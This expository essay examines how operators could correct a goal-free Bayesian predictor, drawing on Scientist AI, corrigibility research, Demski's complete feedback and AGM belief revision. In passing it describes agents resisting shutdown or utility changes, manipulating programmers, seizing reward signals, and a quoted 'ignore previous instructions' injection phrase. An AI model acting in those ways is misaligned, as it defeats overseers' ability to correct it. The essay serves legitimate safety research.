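# Correcting the beliefs of a Bayesian predictor that treats human assertions as fallible evidence

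## What it means to correct a system that has beliefs but no goals

A Bayesian predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability theory as it receives data. If someone asks whether a chemical compound is toxic, it might answer with a probability of 0.95. Interest in building very capable predictors comes largely from worry about AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals that may differ from the ones their developers had in mind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals that is meant to explain the world rather than act in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal account of the part of this system that produces the answers.

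Such a system learns mostly from text that people wrote, and people are often wrong. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a step before training, called contextualization. It turns a sentence from a website or a textbook into a communication act, a record that a certain source asserted the sentence on a certain date. The system treats only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs as factual records, which it takes to be true. The truth of an asserted claim is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the predictor has to infer it from what it helps explain.

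Treating human assertions as fallible evidence keeps the predictor from counting a popular falsehood as fact merely because many people repeat it. The same treatment applies to operators, the people or organizations with authority over the predictor, such as its developer or the body that runs it. When an operator types that an answer is wrong, the predictor receives one more record of a human assertion.

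The operator will sometimes have good reason to complain. Bengio and colleagues call their predictor honest, but they mean only that its answers are calibrated and not shaped by any preference about their effects. They grant that an honest predictor can be mistaken because it started from bad assumptions, had too little data, or could not represent the true state of affairs. Limited computing power causes further errors.

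### Bayes' rule in odds form

A predictor of this kind starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it takes the data into account. Updating on the data yields the posterior. The link between the two is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. The rule then reads:

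posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that compound C is toxic. A laboratory then tests C with a chemical assay that comes out positive for 95 percent of toxic compounds and 5 percent of harmless ones, and the result is positive. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the odds that C is toxic rise from 1:1 to 19:1, and the probability rises to 19/20, or 0.95.

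Strong evidence can leave a hypothesis improbable if its starting probability was low enough. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a medical condition with a probability of 1 in 15,000 and a sign in the eyes that is ten times as probable in people with the condition as in people without it. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of the condition by ten, to only about 1 in 1,500.

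The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence affects the comparison between hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio. The urgency of a correction, or the rank of the person making it, therefore matters only if it changes that ratio. The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so it is easy to calculate how much evidence would reverse a belief. Lowering the probability that C is toxic from 0.95 to 0.5 requires evidence that is 19 times as probable if C is harmless as if it is toxic. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.05 requires a factor of 19 × 19, or 361.

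Now an operator tells the predictor that C is not toxic.

### Why the usual idea of correction does not fit

AI researchers have a word for a system's acceptance of correction by the people responsible for it, which is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion for agents. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements:

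- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems that it creates.

These requirements address a specific danger. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes a utility function U, which scores outcomes. Its programmers realize that they should have given it a different function, U\*, and try to make the change. The agent evaluates this plan using U, and a future in which it pursues U\* scores poorly under U. It therefore has an incentive to block the change, or to make the programmers believe that none is needed. The incentive remains even if the agent understands what the programmers intended,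 because U assigns no value to their intentions.

Even a shutdown button is hard to design. Soares and colleagues examine an agent that earns its ordinary score as long as nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down once somebody does. They prove that if the reward is too low, the agent will give up some of its score to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If the reward is too high, the agent will give up some of its score to make them press it, and might deliberately do harm to alarm them. Setting the reward equal to the score the agent could get without a press removes both incentives in this simple model, but they knew of no solution that met all of their requirements.

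Every step of that argument depends on an agent that ranks outcomes, and a predictor without goals doesn't rank them. Bengio and colleagues try to ensure this through consequence invariance, the rule that training must not favour a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. If the rule works, a predictor that gives a probability of 0.95 today loses nothing when somebody changes it to 0.4 tomorrow, so it has no motive to hide the mistake or talk the operator out of correcting it.

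Whether training can produce such a system is open to dispute. Bengio and colleagues prove that dangerous predictors are improbable, but only under assumptions about how training behaves. In a discussion under the online post *Complete Feedback*, its author argues that any sufficiently rich set of hypotheses includes goal-directed ones, and that rewarding accuracy alone cannot rule them out. This is a serious objection to the safety argument, but the difficulty with correction arises even if the objection fails, so it makes sense to assume here that the system has no goals.

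Telling the predictor it is wrong may not change its answer, even though it does not resist correction. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too heavy does not resist correction either, but telling it about the fault will not fix it. Unlike the scale, the predictor takes in what people say and treats it as evidence. The weight of that evidence depends on source reliability, the predictor's own estimate of how closely a speaker's assertions track the truth. If the predictor considers the operator's sentence about equally probable whether or not C is toxic, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the answer stays close to 0.95.

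Soares and colleagues discuss a similar problem in an agent that has goals but is uncertain about its own utility function and learns about it from people. Its programmers want it to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, and they assume that if it does something alarming, they can correct it by saying they are unhappy. The agent would use their reactions to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them. The predictor's design removes this resistance, but a complaint still counts as data on a question that somebody framed in advance, and it may never correct the mistake in the framing.

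### What would count as a repair

The predictor should not defer to the operator just because the operator says "C is not toxic." The operator may know that the laboratory mixed up two samples, so that the positive result belongs to another compound. But the operator may also have confused two compounds, or may have a product to ship and so a motive to call C safe. The predictor cannot tell these cases apart from the assertion alone.

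Even if C is in fact harmless, the predictor may have done nothing wrong. Out of 100 compounds with the same prior and the same positive assay, about 95 will be toxic, and a well-calibrated predictor gives all 100 a 0.95 probability of being toxic. An operator who knows that C is one of the five harmless compounds has information the predictor lacks, but has not found a fault in the predictor. Missing information and a faulty predictor call for different remedies. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes a related obstacle in language models. Two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their background beliefs differ, so a surprising answer may come from faulty revision or from unusual but reasonable background beliefs. Someone has to examine those beliefs to find out which.

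The property at issue could be called "epistemic corrigibility," but the term has no settled use. The nearest established idea is probably what Hase and colleagues call the problem of complete corrigibility. For them, a corrigible language model would accept any edit to its beliefs, even one that makes it believe the moon is made of cheese. They want to know whether methods for changing beliefs still work in the hardest cases, though they do not recommend such edits for normal operation. In those cases, nobody can say what else the model should then believe.

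A commenter on *Complete Feedback* objects that corrigibility concerns desires, and that it is strange to apply the word to being able to make an AI believe the sky is green. Another essay titled *Corrigibility* uses the term more broadly, for AI systems that help their makers work out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes they made. This broader usage covers correcting an AI's mistaken beliefs.

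In what follows, epistemic corrigibility means that operators can find and repair a system's mistaken beliefs. A merely obedient predictor, which accepted every edit but had no means of showing which of its beliefs were false, would not meet this definition. It would adopt the operator's errors about C as readily as the operator's knowledge. A predictor whose reasoning anyone could inspect but whose errors nobody could correct would also fail to meet the definition.

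### Where an operator can intervene

The predictor reaches its answer of 0.95 through a chain of steps, and a mistake can enter at any of them. There are five places to intervene.

An operator can first correct the data, either by having the laboratory repeat the assay on a fresh sample or by deleting the positive result if a technician entered it in the wrong row. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, new information can reach the predictor in the dataset for a later training run or in the context that accompanies a single question. Either way, the rest of the system works as before.

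A correction can also target the predictor's estimate of the speaker's reliability, which may be too low for an operator who has been right about toxicity for twenty years. The predictor could revise the estimate from a record of past assertions and their outcomes, or someone could set it by hand. Changing the estimate affects beliefs well beyond C, because it alters the weight of everything else the same person says.

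A third place to make corrections is the prior, together with the hypothesis class, which is the set of possible descriptions of the world to which the predictor can give any probability. A prior probability of 0.5 that C is toxic may be unreasonable if hardly any compounds in C's chemical family are toxic. The class may also be too narrow, for example if it contains no hypothesis on which C sets off the assay for a reason unrelated to toxicity. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a hypothesis that beats all its listed rivals may lose to one that nobody has thought of yet, as when a patient has a disease that medicine has not identified.

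The trained weights, the numbers inside the neural network, are a fourth place to make a correction. The network only approximates the posterior, so it might answer 0.95 where an exact calculation from the same prior and data would give 0.6. An operator can train the network further to bring it closer to the exact result. The operator can also use model editing, which changes the weights so that the network answers a particular factual question differently, but leaves the data and the prior behind the old answer unchanged.

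Finally, an operator can leave the belief unchanged and restrict how the answer is used. Bengio and colleagues surround their predictor with ordinary program code that can release an answer, withhold it, or first check the risk of harm from releasing it. A laboratory could use a simpler safeguard and require two toxicologists to sign off before anyone acts on the number.

A correction made in the wrong one of these places can give the right probability for C but cause new errors elsewhere. For example, if the error came from a single result entered in the wrong row, lowering the prior for toxicity would fix the answer about C but make the predictor assign too low a probability of toxicity to every other compound.

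There are three competing views about which of these powers operators should have. The first is that they should correct beliefs only by providing evidence, because an answer changed by command no longer shows what the data support. The second is that they must also be able to change any belief by direct command, since a predictor that updates only on evidence may have errors that no evidence will correct. The third is that even mistaken beliefs can be left alone, provided that people keep control over how the answers are used.

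## The view that beliefs should be corrected only through evidence

Someone who thinks that only evidence should change the predictor's beliefs would tell the operator to leave the answer of 0.95 alone and look for better data on compound C, such as a new assay or a laboratory log that shows the mix-up. On this view, the predictor is useful in the way a thermometer is. Two people who disagree about the temperature can settle the matter by checking the thermometer, because neither of them chose the reading. If an operator could overwrite the predictor's answer, the new answer would only reflect the operator's own opinion.

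Scientist AI is probably the most detailed design that fits this view, although its developers did not present it as a theory of correction. The theorems in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues concern the predictor's accuracy and the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The design's implications for an operator who wants to fix a mistake must therefore be inferred from how its parts work together.

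### How an operator's sentence reaches the predictor

If an operator writes "C is not toxic" in a message on 3 March, contextualization stores the message as a communication act, along with its author and date. Bengio and colleagues point out that this works even for remarks that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is a claim about the world. Likewise, an operator's message that an answer is unacceptable would become a record that the operator objected, with no claim about C.

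Their example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The predictor can accept that the society made this claim and still give the claim itself a negligible probability, because it conflicts with most of the other data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Yoshua Bengio added that the number of people who say the Earth is flat need not matter. A better explanation for their statements may be that they belong to a group with shared false beliefs. If the members would repeat the society's claims whatever the shape of the Earth, their statements are equally probable on a flat Earth and a round one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many of them speak.

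To weigh explanations like these, the predictor works with a second trained model, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Under Requirement 4.6 of the 2026 paper, the Explainer must propose that a claim is true whenever somebody is recorded as asserting it. For the operator's message, it must therefore propose that C is not toxic, and it might also propose that the operator confused C with another compound and that the operator's company wants to sell C.

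Without the requirement, a network could become good at predicting what operators write about compounds and never estimate whether the compounds are toxic. The requirement means that every assertion in the dataset trains the predictor to estimate the truth of something. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor's explanations to rely heavily on these estimates, because they make the explanations simpler. If a compound has a certain property, that one fact helps explain what many people say about it in many settings, whereas a model without the fact has to account for each setting separately.

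The target of training is the posterior, which they write as

P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>)

Here y is the claim, x is the context supplied with the question, P<sub>0</sub> is the prior and D<sub>n</sub> is a dataset of n records. The dataset does not change during a training run. An operator's reaction to an answer after the predictor goes into use can enter only as an ordinary record in a larger dataset, and only a later training run will use it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so an operator who explains the sample mix-up in one exchange will get the old answer in the next unless the context includes the explanation.

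### What correction amounts to

An operator who accepts these rules can still correct the predictor's beliefs, most directly by taking a new measurement. One negative result from the same assay would lower the probability of toxicity from 0.95 to 0.5, and a second would lower it to 0.05, if errors in repeated assays are independent.

An exact calculation should give practically the same answer whether the new results are added to the context of a question or to the dataset, because the formula conditions on x and D<sub>n</sub> in the same way. However, adding them to the context affects only that answer, while adding them to the dataset can affect every answer that the next version of the predictor gives. Until that version exists, the error persists wherever nobody supplies the missing document.

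Operators can also improve the information about sources. Bengio and colleagues attach the speaker's identity, the place of publication and the date to each communication act so that the predictor can weigh sources by their reliability. A record that somebody called C harmless gives the predictor little basis for judging the claim. If the record names a toxicologist who ran a follow-up study, the predictor can connect her statement with others she has made, including some that measurements have since confirmed or refuted.

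Retraining on the larger dataset can correct errors that a direct command would miss or introduce. Suppose that, according to the first record, the tube labelled C tested positive, and according to a newly added laboratory log, a technician had put compound D in that tube. Both records are true. If there is no other evidence about either compound and each started with a 0.5 probability of being toxic, the probability for C should return to 0.5 and the probability for D should rise to 0.95. An operator who ordered the predictor to call C harmless would have made it too confident about C and missed that D is probably toxic.

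The example works only because the first record describes the label on the tube. If contextualization had recorded that compound C itself tested positive, the dataset would contain a false statement that the predictor has to take as true. In the formal scheme, the larger dataset includes all of the old one, so adding the log would not remove the false record, and somebody would have to repair it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization may occasionally misspecify an observation, and they recommend data-quality checks and greater caution in the answers.

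The doubtful record could be easier to find than with an ordinary language model. The system can return the Explainer's proposed statements along with the probability, and in their 2025 proposal Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any step of an explanation in more detail, as scientists do in peer review. An operator who learned that the answer about C depends heavily on the label of one tube would know to check that label. However, Bengio and colleagues expect some predictions to remain intuitive and hard to interpret in full, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain the judgment.

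When the network's answer differs from the exact posterior, the remedy is further training rather than new data. The 2025 proposal calls the resulting doubt computational uncertainty and would reduce it with training examples that the system generates from its own model of the world.

### Why the prior should be neutral

A Bayesian predictor needs a prior, so restricting corrections to evidence would mean little if operators could set the prior to suit themselves. Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior and suggest one that favours short descriptions of the world. In the 2025 proposal's version, the probability of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each extra bit halves the probability, a theory that takes ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. It can still become the more probable theory, but only if the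 data are more than 1,024 times as probable under it as under the rival. Bengio and colleagues also require every causal model in the hypothesis class to start with a probability above zero.

Such a prior still favors simpler theories, meaning those with shorter descriptions, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question. The prior is neutral in the narrower sense that it doesn't favor a theory on the grounds that somebody would like the consequences of believing it. An operator who lowered the prior for toxicity to get C approved would break this neutrality, and someone who later saw a probability of 0.05 could not tell whether it came from the assays or from the operator. A neutral prior and dataset are also among the main ingredients of the safety argument, which does not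 cover cases where someone designs either of them to steer events (see the section on changing the prior).

### Why training must ignore consequences

Consequence invariance extends the same idea from the prior to the training process. Bengio and colleagues apply the rule to real, predicted or merely desired effects, and to the choice between saved versions of the network. Developers may compare versions by how well they fit the fixed dataset, but may not deploy one for a while and keep it because events turned out better.

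They also give the idea a mathematical form. Suppose we swap heads and tails, in every possible future, for all the fair coin tosses that have yet to happen. The past stays the same, and the prior gives each swapped future the same probability as the original. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when we make this kind of swap throughout a question and its context. The exact posterior always passes this test because it depends only on the prior and the dataset, which lies in the past, and the swap changes neither.

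An example from Bengio and colleagues shows what consequence invariance excludes. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecast influences which way it goes. Reflecting the number line about zero leaves the situation unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore cannot use its forecasts to steer the number toward 5 from every starting point, because by symmetry it would have to steer toward −5 as well. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it could still steer toward zero, because the reflection does not move zero. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them.

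These rules do not allow correction by command during training, because they require the exact posterior to be the only predictor with the lowest possible training loss. Suppose an operator could penalize the predictor for disagreeing with them. If the original loss for the answer q about C were (q − 0.95)², and the operator added (q − 0.05)², the total would be lowest at q = 0.5, which neither the evidence nor the operator supports.

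The operator's reasons matter too. If they want a low number because a high one would delay a product, the penalty trains the predictor to give answers that avoid the delay, which the rule against consequence-dependent signals forbids. An operator who sincerely believes that C is harmless has a better reason, but the penalty has the same effect on the network. This is probably the best argument for correcting only through evidence, because an honest expert can usually provide a result, a document or an account of how they know, while an operator with a product to sell may have only the command.

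### How claims stored as facts would reward imitation and flattery

The way developers train ordinary language models shows the problem with a simpler design, which would give operators' statements special status by storing them as facts. In the first stage, a model learns to continue text as a person would. Bengio and colleagues note that asking such a model to make only true statements cannot guarantee truth, because people given the same request still lie and make mistakes. In a later stage, developers usually reward the model for responses that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that both stages give models implicit goals, the first by teaching them to imitate human drives and the second by teaching them to please.

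If contextualization stored operators' statements as facts, a predictor could lower its training loss by predicting what operators will say. Where those statements far outnumber measurements, the best way to predict whether C is toxic would be to predict whether an operator will call it toxic. The predictor would then tell operators what they already believe, even without a goal of pleasing them, because its training would have treated their opinions as the correct answers.

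Disagreement between operators would cause a further problem. If two operators said opposite things about C, the dataset would hold both "C is toxic" and "C is not toxic" as facts. Both can't be true, so a coherent prior gives the dataset a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule then yields no answer. The two records are compatible if they are treated as communication acts, since two people can contradict each other.

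The same treatment offers some protection against outsiders. Attackers sometimes hide a sentence such as "ignore previous instructions" in a web page, hoping that a language model will obey it. The Scientist AI design treats the sentence as a record that the page contained those words. Someone who broke into an operator's account could add a misleading assertion but could not dictate an answer. Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection, because an attacker might corrupt the training data on a large scale or interfere with contextualization.

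### What is proved and what is assumed

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between results that follow from their definitions and claims that rest on informal argument. Correction through evidence relies heavily on those claims.

| Premise | What it requires | Grounds that Bengio and colleagues offer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model in the class | At least one causal model available to the predictor describes the world correctly | Language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model |
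| Informative data | As the dataset grows, it supplies all the information about the true model that observation could supply | They state this as a requirement on data collection |
| Dominance of factual explanations | The best explanations of what people say typically include facts about the world | Facts usually cause beliefs, and one fact can explain many assertions |
| Adequate semantics | The predictor does not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a question | Language models already handle meaning well, and paraphrases, translations and measurements all constrain it |
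| Convergence | With more training, large gaps between the network's answers and the exact posterior become rare | The exact posterior is the only minimum of the training objective |

Their proofs depend on such premises. One result is that the share of people's questions that get an unjustifiably confident answer goes to zero as training continues. At a tolerance of 0.1, for example, an answer counts as unjustifiably confident if the network gives a probability above 0.95 while the exact posterior is below 0.90, or makes the corresponding mistake near zero. Every such answer involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the network's probability and the posterior. The convergence premise already implies that gaps of that size become rare, so the proof, though valid, adds little to that premise.

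The result also applies only to the whole run of questions, not to any one of them. Operators who want to correct a predictor nearly always object to a particular answer, and a predictor could meet the guarantee and still be badly overconfident about C.

The main safety theorem has even less to do with an operator's everyday concerns. It bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss before training starts, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. The theorem concerns predictors whose errors combine to allow some serious harm, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An ordinary wrong answer about a compound is a mistake of this kind. The section on controlling how people use beliefs covers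 the guardrail, and the section on errors that more evidence does not remove covers failures of the premises.

Almost everything above depends on contextualization, but nobody has specified how to do it. The 2026 paper lists the requirements but gives no finished algorithm. Somebody has to decide whether a laboratory's report counts as a measurement or only as a claim that one took place. If it is a measurement, one negative assay lowers the probability of C from 0.95 to 0.5, whereas the effect of a claim depends on how much the predictor trusts the laboratory.

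Bengio and colleagues let the designers of the process give some scientific statements factual status, and their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. This is a well-supported conclusion that someone has chosen to treat as settled, not a single measurement or a mathematical proof. The view that only evidence should change beliefs therefore leaves some room for authority, since the people who decide what counts as a fact can settle a question before the predictor evaluates any evidence.

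### Objections and the lack of tests

The most serious difficulty concerns subjects without measurements. Bengio said on 80,000 Hours that for most topics people would want to ask about, including psychology, history and what people actually want, the data usually consist only of communication acts, which often contradict each other. To the objection that a predictor might not learn to estimate truth in such fields, Bengio and colleagues reply that Requirement 4.6 forces it to practise everywhere and that the links between statements help determine what they mean. They grant that this is a premise that experiments need to check. Even if they are right, an operator who wants to correct an answer about someone's motives may have only another opinion to add.

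An operator can also use evidence to dictate a belief. Suppose C is toxic and an operator repeats the assay until two results come out negative, which would take 40 attempts on average. If the operator records only those two, the predictor's probability that C is toxic falls to 0.05, just as if C had passed two honest tests. The formal model includes variables for which observations reach the dataset, so a predictor might learn to give less weight to results from a laboratory that reports selectively. But Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately skewed data from their analysis. A rule that only evidence may change beliefs therefore needs a second rule about who collects the evidence and what they must report.

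Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, criticized the wider proposal on the grounds that people could easily turn a question-answering system into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio accepts this, and he now wants to build agents with similar safety guarantees on top of the predictor. The criticism is about how people use the answers, so it does not count against the claim that evidence should determine those answers.

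Experiments could settle more of this than argument can, but there is little experimental evidence so far. The 2025 proposal cites methods that approximate a posterior over causal models, but only in narrow fields where theories are short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The July version of the 2026 paper does not test the full predictor empirically and leaves validation to future work. Bengio was more confident on 80,000 Hours, where he said that the design is close to current systems and would not take a decade to build.

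Bengio and colleagues suggest tests for whoever builds the predictor. Researchers could ask paired questions that differ only in form, such as whether C is toxic and whether a certain person said so. They could also check that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and inspect the statements that the Explainer proposes. It would be useful to add a direct test of correction, in which researchers train a predictor on data with a known error, add the record that exposes it, retrain, and check whether the mistaken answer and those that depended on it change.

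## The view that operators must be able to change any belief directly

An operator may know that the predictor is wrong about compound C but have no new assay or laboratory log to add. If only evidence may change beliefs, the predictor will keep answering 0.95 until someone finds new evidence. In *Complete Feedback*, a post from 1 November 2024, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposed that the people who train an AI system should be able to make any change they like to it, including changes to beliefs that no observation tests directly. He calls this a simple, weak notion of corrigibility and applies it to systems with and without goals.

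### Beliefs as prices in a market

Demski states his proposal in terms of logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to fill a gap in probability theory. Under the usual rules, a claim can never be more probable than something it implies. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. But a reasoner with limited computing power who has not worked out the digit should give 7 a probability of about 10 percent, and can improve on that only by calculating more.

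Garrabrant and colleagues treat such a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 0.1. Computer programs called traders, each with its own strategy, buy and sell shares at these prices while a slow process publishes proofs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Traders can profit from persistent mistakes in the prices. For example, if shares in "this digit is a 7" cost 50 cents across many unpredictable digits, a trader could sell every share and earn an average of 40 cents on each.

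The algorithm sets the prices by combining the strategies of more and more traders each day and looking for prices at which the combined trader would neither buy nor sell. Traders that have made money can place larger bets and so have more influence. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, because it wastes computing power and many of its guarantees hold only in the very long run. Demski's proposal therefore concerns the form a learning system should take, and developers could not apply it today.

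### Inserting a trader

Complete feedback here means that the operator can insert any trader into the market. In the original theory, proofs settle the bets. Suppose that measurements settle them too, so that the market can price the statement "C is toxic," and that the price is 95 cents. An operator who thinks this is too high adds a trader with a great deal of money that sells shares whenever they cost more than 5 cents. For each share sold at 95 cents, the trader gains 95 cents if C is harmless and loses 5 cents if C is toxic. If the other traders can't afford to buy everything it offers, the price has to fall to about 5 cents before purchases match sales.

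A trader can also encode a rule. The operator could insert a trader that sells shares in the claim that a compound is toxic whenever the only positive result comes from the laboratory that mixed up its samples. This would correct a pattern of reasoning across many compounds, including some the operator has never heard of.

Demski considers whether this feedback is complete. Traders bet on statements, not on one another, so an operator who wants to get rid of a particular trader seems unable to say so. He answers that a new trader can calculate what the unwanted one will do and make the opposite trades. If the unwanted trader buys 30 shares, the new one sells 30, and the two have no net effect. Developers could also let operators adjust the traders' weights directly.

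Even so, the operator's correction works more like a very large bet than an order. If later measurements show that C is toxic, the inserted trader loses money, and its influence shrinks unless the operator gives it more money. Evidence can still reverse the correction, but this may take a long time if the operator is rich enough.

### What partial feedback leaves out of reach

Demski contrasts his proposal with partial feedback, where people can correct a system on some statements only. The other statements are latent, and the system's hypotheses use them to predict the correctable ones. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The system might hypothesise that users reward good behaviour. It might instead hypothesise that good behaviour means whatever users will reward, in which case manipulating users is as good as helping them. A third hypothesis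 predicts high reward from taking control of the reward signal itself. Demski argues that further rewards cannot rule out the last two, because both are hypotheses about how to get reward. With complete feedback, an operator could bet against them directly.

By this standard, Bengio and colleagues' predictor receives partial feedback, because operators cannot directly correct its estimate of whether an asserted claim is true. This matters little for compound C, which a laboratory can test again. It matters more for a claim about why a ruler started a war 500 years ago, because a predictor that learned to report what historians would say might fit the records as well as one that estimated the truth (see the section on errors that more evidence does not remove).

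Demski concludes that complete feedback is necessary for safety "in some sense," because a system without it will always contain harmful hypotheses that feedback cannot remove. He does not think it is sufficient, because operators also have to notice a harmful hypothesis and know how to oppose it. A hypothesis that starts with enough influence might also manipulate them into strengthening it.

His argument does not show that operators must be able to change any belief directly. A commenter on the post replies that a capable AI system does not need a predictor that can represent every possible hypothesis. Developers could restrict the predictor to a Bayes net, for example, a set of variables connected by probabilities. Operators would not need to be able to reject scheming hypotheses that the predictor could not form. However, a narrow set of hypotheses may also leave out the truth.

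The proposal is also unfinished. When another reader asked for the mathematics, Demski agreed that the idea deserved a better write-up and said it began as a quick private message. Existing theory can guarantee good predictions of the data a system observes, but complete feedback would require a similar guarantee for every statement. Demski only conjectures that a modified version of logical induction could provide it.

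### What happens when a system accepts every command

Hase and colleagues make a similar demand of language models. They argue that if everyone trusted a belief, we would want the model to adopt it, however strongly it conflicted with the model's existing beliefs. They refer to the philosophers Quine and Ullian's "web of beliefs", in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones, but any belief can be overturned. Hase and colleagues allow that developers might reasonably make an exception for absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 5.

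Logicians have studied this kind of obedience since the 1980s. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. It represents what someone believes as a set K of sentences, which includes everything that follows logically from its members. There are no probabilities, so each sentence is either in the set or not. Revising K by a new sentence p produces a new set, K∗p. The success postulate states that p is always in K∗p, whatever K contained.

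Another postulate requires K∗p to be consistent if p is, so old beliefs may have to go. The usual procedure first removes the negation of p and then adds p with all its consequences:

K∗p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose K contains "C tested positive" and "every compound that tests positive is toxic," and therefore also "C is toxic." An operator commands the system to believe that C is not toxic. Removing only "C is toxic" would not work, because it follows from the other two sentences. The system must also give up one of those, and the success postulate does not determine which. Sven Ove Hansson's *Logic of Belief Revision* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) describes a proposal to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, which generally means keeping laws and dropping single facts.

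On that proposal, the system would drop the test result, combine the command with the general rule, and conclude that C did not test positive. If the laboratory tested compound D by mistake, this is a good outcome. If the operator was wrong, the command has produced two false beliefs.

AGM also describes contraction, a command that removes a belief without adding its opposite. This would suit an operator who has learned of the sample mix-up but knows nothing else about C. The system should stop believing that C is toxic, but it has no reason to believe that C is harmless. For a predictor that started with a probability of 0.5, the equivalent is to return to 0.5.

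Reversing a command to remove a belief is hard because restoring the belief could also bring back conclusions that rest on a source nobody trusts any longer. AGM includes a recovery postulate, by which removing a belief and later putting it back restores all the original beliefs. Hansson gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under the recovery postulate, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although only the novel said so.

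Hansson calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. A contradictory command would leave the system believing every sentence in its language, because everything follows from a contradiction. A reasonable person may also find some consistent statements too implausible to accept. The postulate makes sense if new information is always more reliable than old beliefs, but there is no general reason to think it is.

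Models of non-prioritized revision drop this assumption and allow the system to reject new information. In the simplest kind, the system tests whether p is credible enough, revises K if it is, and leaves K unchanged if it isn't. Fermé's thesis presents an operation that does not always accept new information.

The predictor of Bengio and colleagues satisfies the success postulate, which requires new information to be accepted, for records of what operators say but not for the claims themselves. A Bayesian system that accepted a claim with certainty could never revise it, whereas an AGM system could. An operator with direct control should therefore set the probability that C is toxic to, for example, 0.05 rather than 0, so that two independent positive assays could bring it back to 0.95.

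### Training may undo the correction

The commenter who proposed a restricted predictor also doubts that direct edits would last. If an operator's edit increases a system's training loss while some process keeps changing the system to reduce that loss, the process may produce a "repair" that gets around the edit.

The loss from the previous section, (q − 0.95)², shows how this could happen. If an operator changes the answer q from 0.95 to 0.05, the loss rises from 0 to 0.81. If each further training step then closes a fifth of the gap, q is back at about 0.85 after ten steps. This happens because the training data still favour 0.95, and it doesn't require the system to want to keep its old belief. A repair could also be less visible, because the network might still answer 0.05 to the question the operator corrected but 0.95 to a rephrased version.

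How much this matters depends on whether training continues. If nobody trains the network again, nothing will reverse the edit, although it may fail for other reasons (see the section on editing a trained network). The commenter thinks the objection does not apply to language models. It does seem to apply to the predictor of Bengio and colleagues, which takes in new evidence through later training runs. An operator would have to repeat the edit after every run that reversed it.

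Making the commands part of the training objective, like the penalty in the previous section, would end the conflict. But the heavier the penalty for disagreeing with the operator, the closer the answer would come to the operator's number and the less a reader could learn from it about the data. It is hard to see how a design could avoid both the conflict and this loss of information for a claim such as "C is toxic."

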